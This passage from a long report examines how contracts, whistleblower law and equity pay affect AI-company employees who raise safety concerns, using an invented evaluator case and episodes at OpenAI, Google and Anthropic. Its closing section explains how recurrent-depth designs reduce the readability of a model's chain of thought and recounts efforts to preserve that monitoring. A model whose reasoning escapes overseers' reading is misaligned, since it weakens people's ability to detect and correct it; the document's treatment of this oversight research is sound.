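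On 30 October a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who left. On 3 November a spokesperson said that Google had recently removed the part that applied after employment from its terms for new hires. The employees had asked Google to amend existing contracts, but the company did not say whether it would, as NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks* also reports.

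As a result, an employee's position depends on when she joined. A new hire can't publicly disparage Google while she works there but can once she leaves. A colleague with an older contract has agreed never to disparage Google, and has only an executive's word that the company won't enforce this. Spider's Web's *Google rozwija potężną AI. Pracownicy żądają prawa do ostrzegania* (2026), an article in Polish, points out that promising not to apply a term is different from removing it. A court might well hold Google to its promise if an employee had relied on it when speaking out, but she would have to go to court to find out.

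Google's lawyers may not have got round to the old contracts, but the ease of the remedy weakens that excuse. OpenAI released most of its former staff in 2024 by sending them a message, and Google could do much the same with a short letter to everyone who had signed.

### Which terms the law overrides

In Britain, section 43J of the Employment Rights Act 1996 voids any term in an agreement between a worker and her employer to the extent that it would stop her from making a protected disclosure. Because the law supplies the exception that Kirsch complained was missing, its absence matters less in court than it does to someone reading the contract.

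Because of the words "to the extent", the rest of the clause survives, and not all criticism counts as a protected disclosure. The worker must reasonably believe that the information she reveals is in the public interest and tends to show one of certain failures, such as a crime, a breach of a legal duty or a danger to health and safety. Evidence that a model could help people make a weapon might qualify. Liguori's view that Google should not work for armies is a moral objection to contracts that may be lawful, so section 43J might not have helped her. The conditions for going to a newspaper are also stricter than those for going to a regulator.

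American law has no single equivalent. SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to impede a person from communicating with the SEC's staff about a possible breach of securities law, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule applies to private companies as well as listed ones. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, $225,000 over separation agreements that required departing staff to give up whistleblower rewards. An unsafe launch is not in itself a breach of securities law, but the rule could cover a report about one if the company had falsely told investors that it tested its models thoroughly.

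The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives employees another exception. It protects a person who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if her only purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The evaluator in the invented case may not suspect any violation. This is the usual difficulty with American protections because, as Sayidali and colleagues point out, many of the risks that worry safety staff are not yet illegal.

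Labour law limits what a company may put in a severance agreement. In *McLaren Macomb* (2023), the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces employees' right to act together, ruled that an employer could break the law merely by offering severance terms with broad confidentiality and non-disparagement clauses. The ruling concerns pay and working conditions, and the Board does not protect most managers and supervisors. A later Board can also reverse the ruling. California protects workers who speak about unlawful acts in the workplace, such as harassment, but that does little for a former researcher who thinks her old company is building something too dangerous.

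OpenAI's agreements might have been unenforceable for a more basic reason. A commenter on the forum post *Call for attorneys for OpenAI employees and ex-employees* argued that the company had surprised people with new terms and given them nothing new in return. The commenter had not seen the contracts or checked California law, so a lawyer would need to examine the argument before anyone risked two million dollars on it.

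### Why an unenforceable clause can still silence people

A former employee rarely knows for certain that a clause is void. If a lawyer tells her there is a 95 per cent chance that a court would refuse to enforce it, and she has $2 million at stake, speaking out still has an expected cost of $100,000 before legal fees. She would bear all of that cost, while most of the benefit would go to other people. A sensible person might therefore keep quiet, and a secrecy term makes this more likely by discouraging her from asking others about the clause.

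Normally, a company that objects to an ex-employee's criticism must sue her, prove the breach and endure the publicity. Under OpenAI's old terms, the company could have cancelled her units first, and she would have had to sue to recover them. This made a legally doubtful clause much more frightening.

Research on non-compete clauses, which forbid an employee to join a rival, supports this. Starr, Prescott and Bishara (2020), in *The Behavioral Effects of (Unenforceable) Contracts*, used a survey of about 11,500 people in the American labour force. Workers with non-competes were less likely to move to competitors, even in states where courts do not enforce the clauses. Many said the clause was an important reason for turning down an offer, and those who thought a lawsuit likely were more likely to say this. People who sign non-competes may differ from people who don't, so the comparison can't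 prove that the clauses caused all of the difference, but the workers' own explanations suggest that the clauses had some effect.

In *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence*, Sockin, Sojourner and Starr (2022) studied laws in California, Illinois and New Jersey that stopped employers from using NDAs to conceal unlawful conduct at work. They compared reviews on Glassdoor, where workers rate their employers anonymously, before and after these laws and against reviews from other states. Workers became more willing to post negative information once the laws had narrowed the NDAs. This design is stronger than comparing people with and without NDAs, because the workers did not choose when the law changed. The findings may not apply well to AI safety staff, who often speak under their own names and about dangers that break no law.

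The evidence from the AI cases is only anecdotal. According to *Google faces exodus after AI workers resign over tech giant's military contracts* (Paul, 2026), Kirsch wrote that colleagues were scared to discuss AI safety publicly because of their contracts. But current employees also have careers to protect, and would probably be cautious with no clause at all. The June 2024 open letter in which AI employees demanded a right to warn the public is similarly hard to interpret. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* observes that the signatories made few specific allegations, and suggests that their remaining agreements may have prevented them from making more. That is plausible, but people with little to reveal would also have made few allegations. This ambiguity hurts companies with broad secrecy terms too, since they can't use an ex-employee's silence as evidence that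 all is well.

### The companies' reasons for secrecy

AI developers have good reasons to want NDAs. A rival could save months of work by learning how a model was trained, and a thief could use a description of the company's security. Some safety information is itself dangerous. An evaluator who published exactly how she got a model to help with a biological weapon would be giving instructions to the people she was worried about. Companies also hold secrets that belong to customers and to the outside laboratories that test their models.

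Google cites commercial sensitivity to justify DeepMind's non-compete clauses, which can keep senior researchers from joining rivals for a year. TechSpot's *Google's DeepMind accused of paying AI staff to do nothing* quotes a spokesperson saying that the company uses them "selectively to protect our legitimate interests". The same reasoning justifies a good deal of confidentiality, but not a ban on criticism, because an employee can say that her company is reckless without revealing confidential information.

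A non-disparagement clause needs some other justification. If both sides in a settlement want to end a quarrel and stop insulting each other, a mutual clause is a fair way to do it. A company may also fear that a former employee will exploit her inside knowledge while describing it inaccurately. Spider's Web notes that a critic on the staff can misjudge a risk or not know the whole background, and criticizing her employer doesn't make her impartial. But the company can answer her publicly, and it usually has more evidence and many more people to write the reply. A lifelong ban on disparagement is out of proportion to this problem, particularly at companies that ask the public to trust their account of their own safety.

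### What the evaluator may say, and to whom

Suppose the evaluator has signed an ordinary NDA and a non-disparagement clause like the one in the older DeepMind contracts. She wants to tell someone about the shortened test and to say that she thinks the company is taking too much risk.

| Listener | The shortened test | Her opinion of the company |
|---|---|---|
| Her managers and the board's safety committee | Yes | Yes |
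| Colleagues | Yes, if they have access to the test plan | Generally yes |
| Her own lawyer | Yes, in confidence, to get legal advice | Yes |
| A regulator | Yes, if a law protects that particular report | Yes, as part of a protected report |
| An outside evaluator working with the company | Only what the company has authorized her to share | Risky, unless the company has invited frank comment |
| A journalist or the public | No, outside the narrow cases that the law protects | No, unless the clause is void or the company has waived it |
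| A friend at a rival company | No | No, on the same terms |

If her contract contained only the NDA, most answers in the last column would change to "yes". She could then tell a journalist that AI companies test their models too hastily, as long as she did not use the biology test as an example. Avoiding it would be difficult in an interview, because the journalist will then ask for an example.

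She should ask the company to put any waiver in writing and to word it so that it covers both current and former staff. She should also keep a copy of every agreement she has signed. But taking home a copy of the test plan could break the NDA, even if she never showed it to anyone.

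## What equity puts at stake

An employee who is free to criticize her company can still lose a lot of money by doing so, because AI developers pay their staff largely in equity (shares or rights to shares). OpenAI's equity pay averages roughly $1.5 million per employee, about 34 times what large technology companies typically paid before going public, according to Jacobs in *OpenAI's employee compensation dwarfs every major tech IPO*. At Anthropic, people with stock options had paper gains of $119 billion at the end of September 2026, according to VCCircle's *Anthropic's record $81-bn IPO to mint thousands of millionaires*. They had already earned about $73 billion of that and would earn the rest only if they stayed.

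### How shares tie staff to a company

A grant is a promise of equity that an employee earns by continuing to work. It may consist of restricted stock units, which turn into shares once she meets the conditions, or options, which let her buy shares at a fixed "strike price" whatever they are worth by then. If the strike price is $10 and the shares trade at $50, she gains $40 on each share she buys. If the shares fall below $10, the options are worth nothing to her.

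Employees earn equity gradually, or "vest", usually over four years. Many grants also have a cliff, a minimum period before anything vests. SmartAsset's *OpenAI Employee Stock Compensation* gives the example of a one-year cliff, under which someone who leaves after 11 months gets nothing and someone who leaves after 12 gets a quarter of the grant. An employee who leaves later keeps what has vested and automatically loses the rest, whether she resigned or was dismissed. The company doesn't have to accuse her of anything or decide to punish her. Employers use vesting mainly to keep people from joining rivals (Meta lured more than 20 away from OpenAI in 2025), but the prospect of losing unvested equity deters critics just as well.

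A repurchase right lets the company buy back vested shares, typically after an employee leaves. An employee who is paid the market price misses only the shares' later growth, but one who is paid much less loses value she had already earned. That is why the wide powers behind OpenAI's old exit agreements were frightening.

Shares in a private company are hard to sell, so companies arrange tender offers, in which the company or outside investors buy from staff at a set price. The company decides when to hold one, who may take part and how much each person may sell. An employee in a dispute might reasonably worry about missing the next one.

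After a company goes public, staff can sell their shares on the open market, but they usually have to wait out a lock-up, an agreement not to sell for a fixed period. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Weighs Shareholder Sales In Mega-IPO, Breaking From SpaceX* gives 180 days as the customary length. A lock-up doesn't take shares away from a critic, but it keeps her wealth tied to the share price for longer, which gives her a reason to dislike bad news about the company.

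### Current terms at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI is still private, and Altman has said it will not go public in 2026. It used to make new staff wait six months before any equity vested, but Jacobs reports that it has dropped this waiting period. A new employee who resigns after three months should therefore keep some equity. SmartAsset found no single standard award in OpenAI's hiring materials, so she would need to check her own grant agreement, particularly for a repurchase right. OpenAI promised in May 2024 not to cancel vested units, but that promise may not cover buying them back at a low price.

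OpenAI's staff have had several chances to sell their shares. In October 2025, more than 600 current and former employees sold $6.6 billion of shares, and about 75 of them sold the maximum of $30 million each, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's internal share sale minted roughly 75 multimillionaires*. Sellers had to have held their shares for at least two years. Mint's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion ahead of potential IPO* reports that the company later bought back roughly $7 billion more. Both sales included former employees, so people who had resigned could still sell, but OpenAI could exclude them from future sales.

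Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share. Most of its restricted stock units vest over four years of service, with a further condition linked to the IPO (NDTV Profit, *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus*). There is also a six-month cliff, according to Coxon, who resigned two months before reaching it (Mills, 2026, *Scoop*).

Anthropic's employees could sell 10 per cent of their shares on the first day of trading, and they may sell another 35 per cent after the company publishes its annual results early in 2027. After that, most must use a trading plan that fixes the number of shares, the price and the date in advance. Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* says that many will have to wait 60 days between making a plan and selling. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* says that the lock-up schedule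 also covers former employees, so employees do not lose the right to sell just by leaving.

Preset plans could even help staff who dissent internally a little. A wealth manager who advises Anthropic employees said the plans might let executives discuss sensitive matters more openly, because staff can't trade on what they hear. An evaluator who wants to know why leadership overruled her might get a fuller answer.

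### A grant at month 18

Suppose the evaluator in the invented case has a grant worth $4 million at the current share price, vesting evenly over 48 months. She is at month 18, so $1.5 million has vested and $2.5 million has not. Another $83,000 or so vests each month she stays.

If speaking up carries a 20 per cent chance of dismissal, her expected loss is a fifth of her unvested equity, or $0.5 million. If refusing to sign an exit agreement carries a 30 per cent chance of losing her vested shares, her expected loss is $0.45 million. Resigning would certainly cost her all $2.5 million of her unvested equity.

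The table varies the odds and the share price, assuming she holds stock units. All figures are in millions of dollars, before tax.

| What she does | Share price halves | Price stays the same | Price triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaks up, 5% chance of dismissal | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.38 |
| Speaks up, 20% chance | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| Speaks up, 50% chance | 0.63 | 1.25 | 3.75 |
| Refuses the exit agreement, 5% chance of losing vested shares | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
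| Refuses the exit agreement, 30% chance | 0.23 | 0.45 | 1.35 |
| Refuses the exit agreement, 60% chance | 0.45 | 0.90 | 2.70 |
| Resigns | 1.25 | 2.50 | 7.50 |

These costs can combine. The company will not give her an exit agreement until she leaves, so resigning and then refusing to sign has an expected cost of $2.95 million. If she would also refuse to sign after a dismissal, the expected cost of speaking up rises from $0.5 million to $0.59 million.

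Her chance of being dismissed depends heavily on what she does. A memo to her manager might carry a 2 per cent chance, which makes the expected cost $50,000. If she gives the test plan to a journalist and puts the chance at 80 per cent, the expected cost is $2 million. Both percentages are guesses, as hers would be, but the gap between them is large enough to give her a financial reason to try persuasion first, whether or not she trusts leadership.

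At month 36, she would have $3 million vested and $1 million unvested. Speaking up would then cost her $0.2 million at the original odds, but refusing the exit agreement would cost her $0.9 million. A company's financial leverage over her shrinks as her shares vest, unless it can also take vested shares.

A rising share price can greatly increase the amount an employee stands to lose. According to Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret*, investors in March 2025 paid the equivalent of $5.61 for each Anthropic share, and the board's valuation 18 months later works out at about $71.43. Stock units worth $4 million at the start of that period would have grown to about $51 million by the end. Nearly $32 million would still be unvested at month 18, so a 20 per cent chance of dismissal would mean an expected loss of more than $6 million.

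The share price can also move a lot in a day. Anthropic's shares peaked almost 39 per cent above the issue price on their first day and closed about 17 per cent above it, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow*. Unvested equity worth $2.5 million at the issue price would have lost more than $0.5 million between the high and the close, slightly more than the expected cost of speaking up.

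The calculation exaggerates her loss because unvested equity is pay for work she has not yet done, and after leaving she can be paid for other work. If a new employer gave her $600,000 of equity a year, she would earn $1.5 million over the remaining 30 months and be only $1 million worse off. But a new employer is unlikely to match a grant that has grown twelvefold, so leaving is expensive mostly because the share price has risen. The calculation also ignores risk aversion. For someone with few savings, a one-in-five chance of losing $2.5 million is worse than a certain loss of $0.5 million, even though the expected loss is the same.

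### Fear, judgement and freedom

Equity may influence what the evaluator thinks as well as whether she says it. If restoring the four-week test would delay the launch and cut the share price by 10 per cent, she would lose $400,000 on her whole grant even if nobody punished her. She may be a little too ready to believe that one week is enough. This bias is harder to notice than fear, because she would sincerely report that she saw no problem.

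There is very little direct evidence on how equity affects employees' views of the danger. The strongest claim, that people with a large stake can't see the danger, looks wrong. Axios reported that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees thought their companies' most powerful models were unsafe to release. The report came out five days after Anthropic's flotation, when some of those employees had probably never been richer. But it relied on a few dozen sources, so we can't infer from it how worried their colleagues would be if those colleagues owned no shares.

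A researcher could compare the risk estimates of employees just above and just below a cut-off such as OpenAI's two-year holding rule, since they should be alike in most other ways. Asking employees for their estimates before and after they sold shares in a tender offer would be less reliable, because someone who already fears a disaster may sell sooner.

Equity can also make people bolder once they have sold it. An employee with $10 million in the bank can lose $2.5 million without changing how she lives. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic had cashed out $14 billion by June 2026, according to *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026). The research firm Sacra estimates that about 2,800 current and former Anthropic employees could hold at least $1 million each in vested equity, though VCCircle notes that Reuters could not verify such estimates.

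Mills observes that other researchers who resigned over safety did so after years of work, and presumably after their stock had vested. This fits both the idea that money frees people to leave and the idea that trust in leadership takes years to wear away. The two explanations are hard to separate when wealth and length of service grow together. Coxon is a partial exception, since he gave up all his Anthropic equity but still had shares in OpenAI. Anthropic's next selling window, in early 2027, will be a rough test. If a lack of cash has been keeping people quiet, open criticism and resignations should increase after it.

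### Stock options and silence about fraud

The best-known study of equity and whistleblowing, *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* (Call, Kedia and Rajgopal, 2016), examines whether companies that misreport their finances use stock options to keep ordinary staff quiet. Employees who hold options have a reason not to report fraud, because exposing it usually lowers the share price and loses them money. The sample covered 784 cases at 663 American companies that faced shareholder class actions between 1996 and 2011, according to Human Resources Online's *Shares in return for silence*.

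While they were misreporting, the companies granted their rank and file more options than similar firms did, and more than they themselves granted in other years. Fortune (2017) reports the increase as 14 per cent. The misreporting firms that granted more options were also more likely to avoid whistleblower allegations.

Neither result proves that the options bought silence. In a discussion of the paper, Sloan (2016) called the evidence "largely circumstantial" and puzzling in several respects. One other possible explanation is that a fast-growing company short of cash might pay its staff in options and also be tempted to inflate its profits, without connecting the two. The sample also contains only companies that were sued, so it leaves out any fraud that silent employees kept hidden.

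CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Rank and File Equity Compensation Affects Earnings Management* (2019) describes results suggesting that auditors and other monitors watch financial reporting more closely when ordinary staff receive large equity grants. *How Stock Options Influence Whistleblowing Intentions* points out that shareholders should in theory want to stop a fraud before it grows, so owning stock could encourage people to report one. It also cites Rose, Brink and Norman (2018) as finding that unrestricted stock reduces whistleblowing. This may be because people who can sell at any time hope to do so before the scandal breaks. By the same reasoning, a long lock-up might make an AI employee more willing to raise a problem she expects to surface within the year.

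The study probably carries over to AI developers in one respect, which is that people become more reluctant to report bad news when it would cost them money. The size of the effect may not carry over at all. An exposed fraud lowers the share price because the price rested on false figures, whereas investors may not mind hearing that a model is dangerous, particularly if they take it as a sign that the model is powerful. Coxon's resignation post drew more than 115 million views in September 2026, and Anthropic still sold its shares above the range it had first proposed. (They might have sold for even more without him.)

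The motive for the grants is different too. Call and colleagues found that companies granted more options when they had something to hide. AI developers give large grants to nearly all their staff every year because they compete for the same people. This isn't evidence of a plan to silence anyone, but a grant can have that effect even if the company didn't intend it.

Finally, an accountant who finds invented revenue knows that something is wrong, while the evaluator has to judge whether a one-week test is good enough. A financial stake can influence her judgement much more easily than the accountant's. A study of AI staff might therefore find less deliberate silence than Call and colleagues suspected and more honest doubt about whether there was anything to report.

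### Remedies

The easiest remedy is a promise never to take back vested equity. In the example, this removes the $0.45 million cost of refusing an exit agreement, but it does not protect the $2.5 million that has not vested. The company gives up nothing by making the promise unless it wanted to use the threat of taking vested equity. The promise should be part of the grant agreement, because an announcement is easier to withdraw.

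A company could protect some of that by letting extra equity vest for anyone it dismisses after they raise a concern. Executives sometimes get similar terms. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, would get 12 months' salary and some additional vesting if the company dismissed him without cause or he left for good reason. If the evaluator's contract gave her a further 12 months of vesting, dismissal would cost her $1.5 million instead of $2.5 million, and the expected cost of speaking up would fall to $0.3 million.

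A company could object that an employee who expected to be fired for poor work would quickly file a safety concern. This worry is fair, so someone has to decide whether a concern was sincere and whether a dismissal had another cause. If the company alone decides, the protection is much weaker, because an employer in a dispute will usually say it had good cause.

Anthropic encourages staff to donate vested shares to charity. Protos reports that the company may match donated shares one for one for people whose offer letters date from 17 May 2024 or later. Anthropic recorded a $2 billion expense for matching the shares that staff donated in August 2026. Donors may also gain some formal influence, because employees receive special voting shares almost entirely in proportion to the stock they pledge to charity, according to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

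Once an employee has donated her shares, the company can't use them to threaten her and she can't get rich from them. A pledge to donate shares that have yet to vest may have the opposite effect. Suppose the evaluator has pledged half her grant and the company will match it. Dismissal would cost her $1.25 million and the charity $2.5 million. If she cares about the charity as much as about herself, she now has $3.75 million to lose instead of $2.5 million. She may also want the share price to rise for the charity's sake, which can distort her judgement about risk as easily as wanting the money for herself.

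A legal-defence fund, paid for by outside donors, would help most when the company makes a threat that a court might not uphold. If the company knows that she can afford to fight, it may be less likely to try to take her vested shares. Cutting the chance that it does so from 30 to 10 per cent would save her $0.3 million in expectation. But a lawyer can't do much about unvested equity if the contract plainly says that she loses it on leaving, unless the dismissal itself was unlawful.

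Rewards could in principle cover the whole loss. The SEC pays whistleblowers between 10 and 30 per cent of the money it collects in cases with more than $1 million in sanctions. Romanek (2016), in *Do Options Counter Whistleblower Bounties?*, examines whether stock options cancel out this incentive. The study by Call and colleagues provides little evidence on this, because Congress created the rewards in 2010 and the sample ends in 2011.

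If the evaluator thinks her report has a one-in-ten chance of earning a reward, the reward would have to be $5 million to balance an expected loss of $0.5 million. That would require sanctions of about $17 million at the highest award rate and $50 million at the lowest. The $225,000 fine in the Monolith case would have earned her nothing. The SEC also pays only for reports of securities violations, so it would not reward her for reporting a rushed but lawful safety test. A government that wanted to reward such reports would have to find the money elsewhere, because there would be no fine to share.

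## Persuading leadership by argument and evidence

The easiest thing the evaluator can do about her shortened biology test is write to her managers. It takes an afternoon and may lose her a little goodwill. Their reply also helps her learn whether they have a reason she didn't know about.

### Preparing the case

She needs to put five things on the page.

1. The decision she wants to change. "The company rushes its safety tests" describes a tendency, and nobody can reverse a tendency by Friday. Somebody decided to run the biology test for one week instead of four, and can undo that.
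2. The evidence, with what she has seen kept apart from what she infers from it.
3. The harm, including who would suffer it and whether the company could repair it afterwards. If the company's own policy describes that harm, she should borrow the policy's wording.
4. The cheapest remedy she would accept, which may fall well short of the one she wants.
5. The last date on which an answer could still change anything. This usually comes well before the launch, because other teams need time to act on it.

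Next she has to find the person who can decide. At OpenAI the chief executive or his delegate approves a launch, but he probably doesn't set the length of each test. Someone much less senior may have shortened the test and could quietly restore the lost time. That person may not know what the other three weeks were for. Ethan Burris, a management researcher at the University of Texas at Austin, warns in the university's *Companies that quiet employee opinions alienate workers* (2009) that a manager on the edge of a workplace's communication network depends on other employees to hear what is going on.

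Before sending anything, she should show a draft to two or three colleagues who have access to the test plan, ideally including one who often disagrees with her. They may find a mistake, or know that an outside laboratory has already run a similar test.

Afterwards she should send a short summary of the answer as she understood it, including who gave it and why, and ask for corrections. Managers and employees can remember the same conversation differently. *Speaking Up vs. Being Heard* examines how far employees and their managers disagree about how much the employee speaks up, and how that disagreement relates to performance ratings and dismissals. She should keep the message on the company's systems because her NDA covers its contents.

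### The evaluator's memo

With some invented details, her memo might read:

> I'm asking you to reconsider cutting the biology test from four weeks to one. One week covers the standard questions, but it leaves out the trials with novices and most of our attempts to get round the model's refusals. When we tested the last model, we got our most worrying result in week three. If this model can guide a beginner through making a known weapon and we miss it, we will release it with ordinary safeguards, and we can't take back help that someone has already had. I'd like the other three weeks, but if the launch date can't move, I'd accept launching on time with the stricter biology safeguards on until we finish. The safeguards team needs to know by 12 June. If you have other test results, or another reason to think one week is enough, please tell me, because it could change my mind.

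The fallback matters most because her manager can agree to it without moving the launch date. She doesn't guess at anyone's motives in the memo, because she doesn't know them and he would certainly dispute her guesses.

If her manager likes numbers, she can attach a short calculation. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the model could give a novice real help. The full four-week test would catch 90 per cent of such models, the one-week version would catch half, and neither would raise false alarms. Under these assumptions, a clean result would lower the chance that the model is dangerous to about 2 per cent after the full test, but only to about 11 per cent after the short one. He may reject her inputs, but they will then at least be arguing about how much the short test would miss.

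### What research says about influencing superiors

In 1980 the psychologist David Kipnis and two colleagues asked 165 people to describe how they had got their way at work, then gave 754 others a questionnaire based on the answers. They sorted the tactics into eight groups, including reasoning, ingratiation, exchange, coalitions and sanctions. Later researchers revised the list and tried to find out which tactics work.

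*How do I get my way?* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2017) pooled 49 independent samples, totalling 8,987 people, to compare how 11 influence tactics related to task and relationship outcomes. Six tactics were associated with better outcomes: rational persuasion, inspirational appeals, ingratiation, consultation, collaboration (offering to help with the work) and apprising (explaining what the other person stands to gain). Pressure was associated with worse outcomes. Only rational persuasion was consistently associated with better outcomes of both kinds, whatever the direction of influence and however the researchers measured it.

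This supports starting with evidence, but it doesn't show that evidence usually persuades leadership. A positive statistical relationship can be weak, and people may reason with bosses who already listen and pressure those who don't, which could make reasoning look more effective than it is. Coalition is on neither list, which is a reason to value allies more for checking the memo than for signing it.

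Jane Dutton, Susan Ashford and their colleagues study issue selling, which means getting top managers to notice a problem and act on it. For a 2001 study they collected 82 accounts of successful and unsuccessful attempts from 42 middle managers at a non-profit hospital. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Issue Selling in the Organization* groups the managers' tactics into packaging (tying an issue to a business plan or to the hospital's existing goals), involvement (bringing in peers and superiors) and process (preparing well, using formal channels and choosing when to raise the issue). The accounts are recollections from a single hospital, and a manager whose idea succeeded may give too much credit to her own timing.

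Timing also depends on the audience. *Reading the wind* (Dutton, Ashford and colleagues, 1997) found that middle managers most often named top management's willingness to listen and a supportive culture as signs that it was a good time to raise an issue. An employee has little control over either, so a failed proposal doesn't necessarily mean she explained it badly.

### How managers react to a challenge

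*The Risks and Rewards of Speaking Up* (Burris, 2012) compared challenging suggestions, which aim to change an accepted policy or practice, with supportive ones, which defend it. According to the Institute for Public Relations' *Upward Communication*, the first of Burris's three studies covered 281 restaurant managers and their supervisors, and managers who made more challenging suggestions tended to get worse performance ratings.

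That result alone could mean that weaker performers complain more. In the second study, 45 business students and professionals played a manager and read about an employee who spoke up in one way or the other. They rated the challenger as less loyal, more threatening and worse at the job, and were less likely to take up her ideas. The readers had no history with the employee, so her past work can't explain the difference. The third study put 204 undergraduates into teams of four to plan supplies for a bookshop chain, and challengers again got lower ratings and less support for their ideas. Students in a one-off exercise have less reason than a real manager to care whether a warning is correct, so the penalty may be smaller where mistakes have serious consequences. But real managers also have reputations to protect, which could make the penalty larger.

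The evaluator can honestly say that she is defending an existing practice against a late change, because the original plan was four weeks. An employee who objects to the company's whole direction can't honestly make that argument.

Her message is still a warning. Researchers call this "prohibitive voice", as opposed to "promotive voice", which suggests improvements, and MacMillan et al. (2020) note that a listener can take either as a challenge. The University of Notre Dame's *Concerns often not offered or accepted in close employee-manager relationships* reports that leaders who felt close to an employee were no more receptive to warnings from that employee, though the researchers had expected them to be. She should therefore choose the manager with the authority to restore the test over the one she gets on with best.

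### Advocates inside large technology companies

The closest evidence to her situation comes from *RAI Advocacy* (2025), by Duran, Passi and Vorvoreanu. They interviewed 22 people who push for "responsible AI", a broad term covering fairness, privacy and safety. Sixteen worked at the same large technology company as two of the authors. Only eight of the 22 had responsible AI in their job descriptions. The interviewees described five challenges, which they addressed with 14 communication strategies.

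| Challenge | Strategies |
|---|---|
| Colleagues know little about responsible AI | Speak up when the subject arises; use alarming examples; adapt the message to the listener |
| Colleagues don't see how it applies to their product | Show its business value; cite company policy; build on values they already hold, such as privacy |
| Colleagues see advocates as opponents | Offer a partnership; stress shared goals; avoid the term "responsible AI"; talk through how a system could go wrong |
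| Nobody is sure which risks a product has | Ask people with different expertise; write short, specific documents |
| Nobody is sure how to reduce the risks | Accept small gains and compromises; draw on a network of colleagues |

One interviewee showed executives a table of 50 rows, all red and all at the lowest stage of a scale from "crawl" to "walk" to "run". The executives wanted to reach "walk", and the approach worked because the interviewee told them how many people and how much time that would take. Another interviewee pointed out that even sympathetic managers need something to pass on, such as a one-page summary, to argue the case when its author isn't in the room.

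A well-prepared argument can still fail. One interviewee refined a business case with several levels of management, but an executive heard it as an accusation that the technology was racist. Many interviewees avoided quoting company policy while gentler methods were available. One compared policy to a hammer and advised starting with a light tap.

An advocate who makes the business case that safety will please customers may be right, but she also teaches executives to ask what safety will earn. This drawback matters more when the risks are severe. The evaluator's three weeks may earn nothing, so she would do better to admit the lost time and explain why it is worth it.

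The interviewees found this exhausting. Many did it on top of their normal jobs, with little recognition, and one said that "getting shut down over and over again" hurt their self-esteem. Another had started focusing on colleagues who already cared. This is a sensible way to save energy, but it means the people who most need persuading hear less.

Duran and colleagues did not test whether any of the strategies worked. They relied on what volunteers in the United States and Canada chose to tell them, at a time when American policy favoured this kind of work. They had reason to stop looking for new themes, because the interviews became repetitive about halfway through and people at other companies described very similar problems. Their list is therefore a fair guide to what advocates try, but a weaker guide to persuading a chief executive, because much of the work took place with product teams.

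### Kokotajlo's appeal to Altman

In 2023 Daniel Kokotajlo, the governance researcher who later refused OpenAI's exit terms, urged Altman to "pivot to safety" by putting more resources into safeguards and pushing less hard to release new models. Kokotajlo told the New York Times that Altman claimed to agree but that very little changed, Sherry reports in *Why OpenAI Employees Are Calling for Whistleblower Protections*.

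This is Kokotajlo's account, and Altman may remember it differently. As reported, the request was easy to accept because it committed Altman to nothing specific. Altman could have believed that OpenAI was already pivoting, or meant to pivot after the next release. If Kokotajlo had asked for a specific number of researchers by a specific month, Altman might have refused, but Kokotajlo would have learned Altman's position much sooner.

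A numerical commitment doesn't guarantee action either. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* recounts that OpenAI had promised 20 per cent of its computing power to the Superalignment team, but Jan Leike, who jointly led the team, said on leaving that it had been "struggling for compute". The number did make the failure easy to see, because a research team knows whether it has received the computing power it was promised, whereas nobody can measure how far a company has pivoted.

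### Balesni's proposal to keep reasoning visible

Mikita Balesni's attempt in 2026 was much more specific. It concerned developers' ability to monitor a model by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out. In 2025, before joining OpenAI, Balesni and Tomek Korbak led a paper arguing that developers should preserve this ability. Their co-authors included leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

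A change in design could take away the ability to read a model's reasoning. A language model passes information through a series of layers and then produces a token, which is a word or part of one. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* describes a design called recurrent depth, in which information goes through some layers again before the model writes anything. A model with 100 layers looped twice might reason nearly as well as one with 200 while needing less memory, but more of its thinking happens where nobody can read it. OpenAI introduced the technique with GPT-6 Astra and acknowledged in its report on that model "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" compared with earlier models.

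*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal story in Hindustan Times, describes how Balesni circulated proposals at OpenAI to avoid more opaque models. In the summer Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the non-profit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such models. Balesni posted a link to it in an internal channel with about two dozen members, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August Balesni and others at OpenAI had written a similar proposal, under which companies would agree not to pursue designs that stop people from seeing a model's reasoning. He says he showed it to colleagues, a senior executive and a board member. He also says OpenAI authorized him to speak to Greenblatt about it, and that he then sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets.

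Balesni followed most of the procedure above well. He named a type of design to avoid, found allies and reached people with authority. But nobody at OpenAI could grant his whole request, because it also required rival companies to agree. An executive could have promised that OpenAI would hold back if its rivals did, but even that would have meant giving up an advantage the company already had.

Pachocki, one of OpenAI's leaders, said in September that he too was concerned about monitorability, but that the depth of computation in the company's current models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". This is relevant because a small amount of looping hides less than a large amount, but it doesn't address the fear that later models will loop more.

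On 9 October, after OpenAI had dismissed Balesni, its research leaders agreed that preserving monitorability "requires an industry-wide commitment, including from OpenAI". Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* prints their statement in full. The leaders pointed to the company's research on the subject, but set no limit on future designs and no date for the commitment. Each company can sincerely support an industry-wide rule while waiting for the others to adopt it first.

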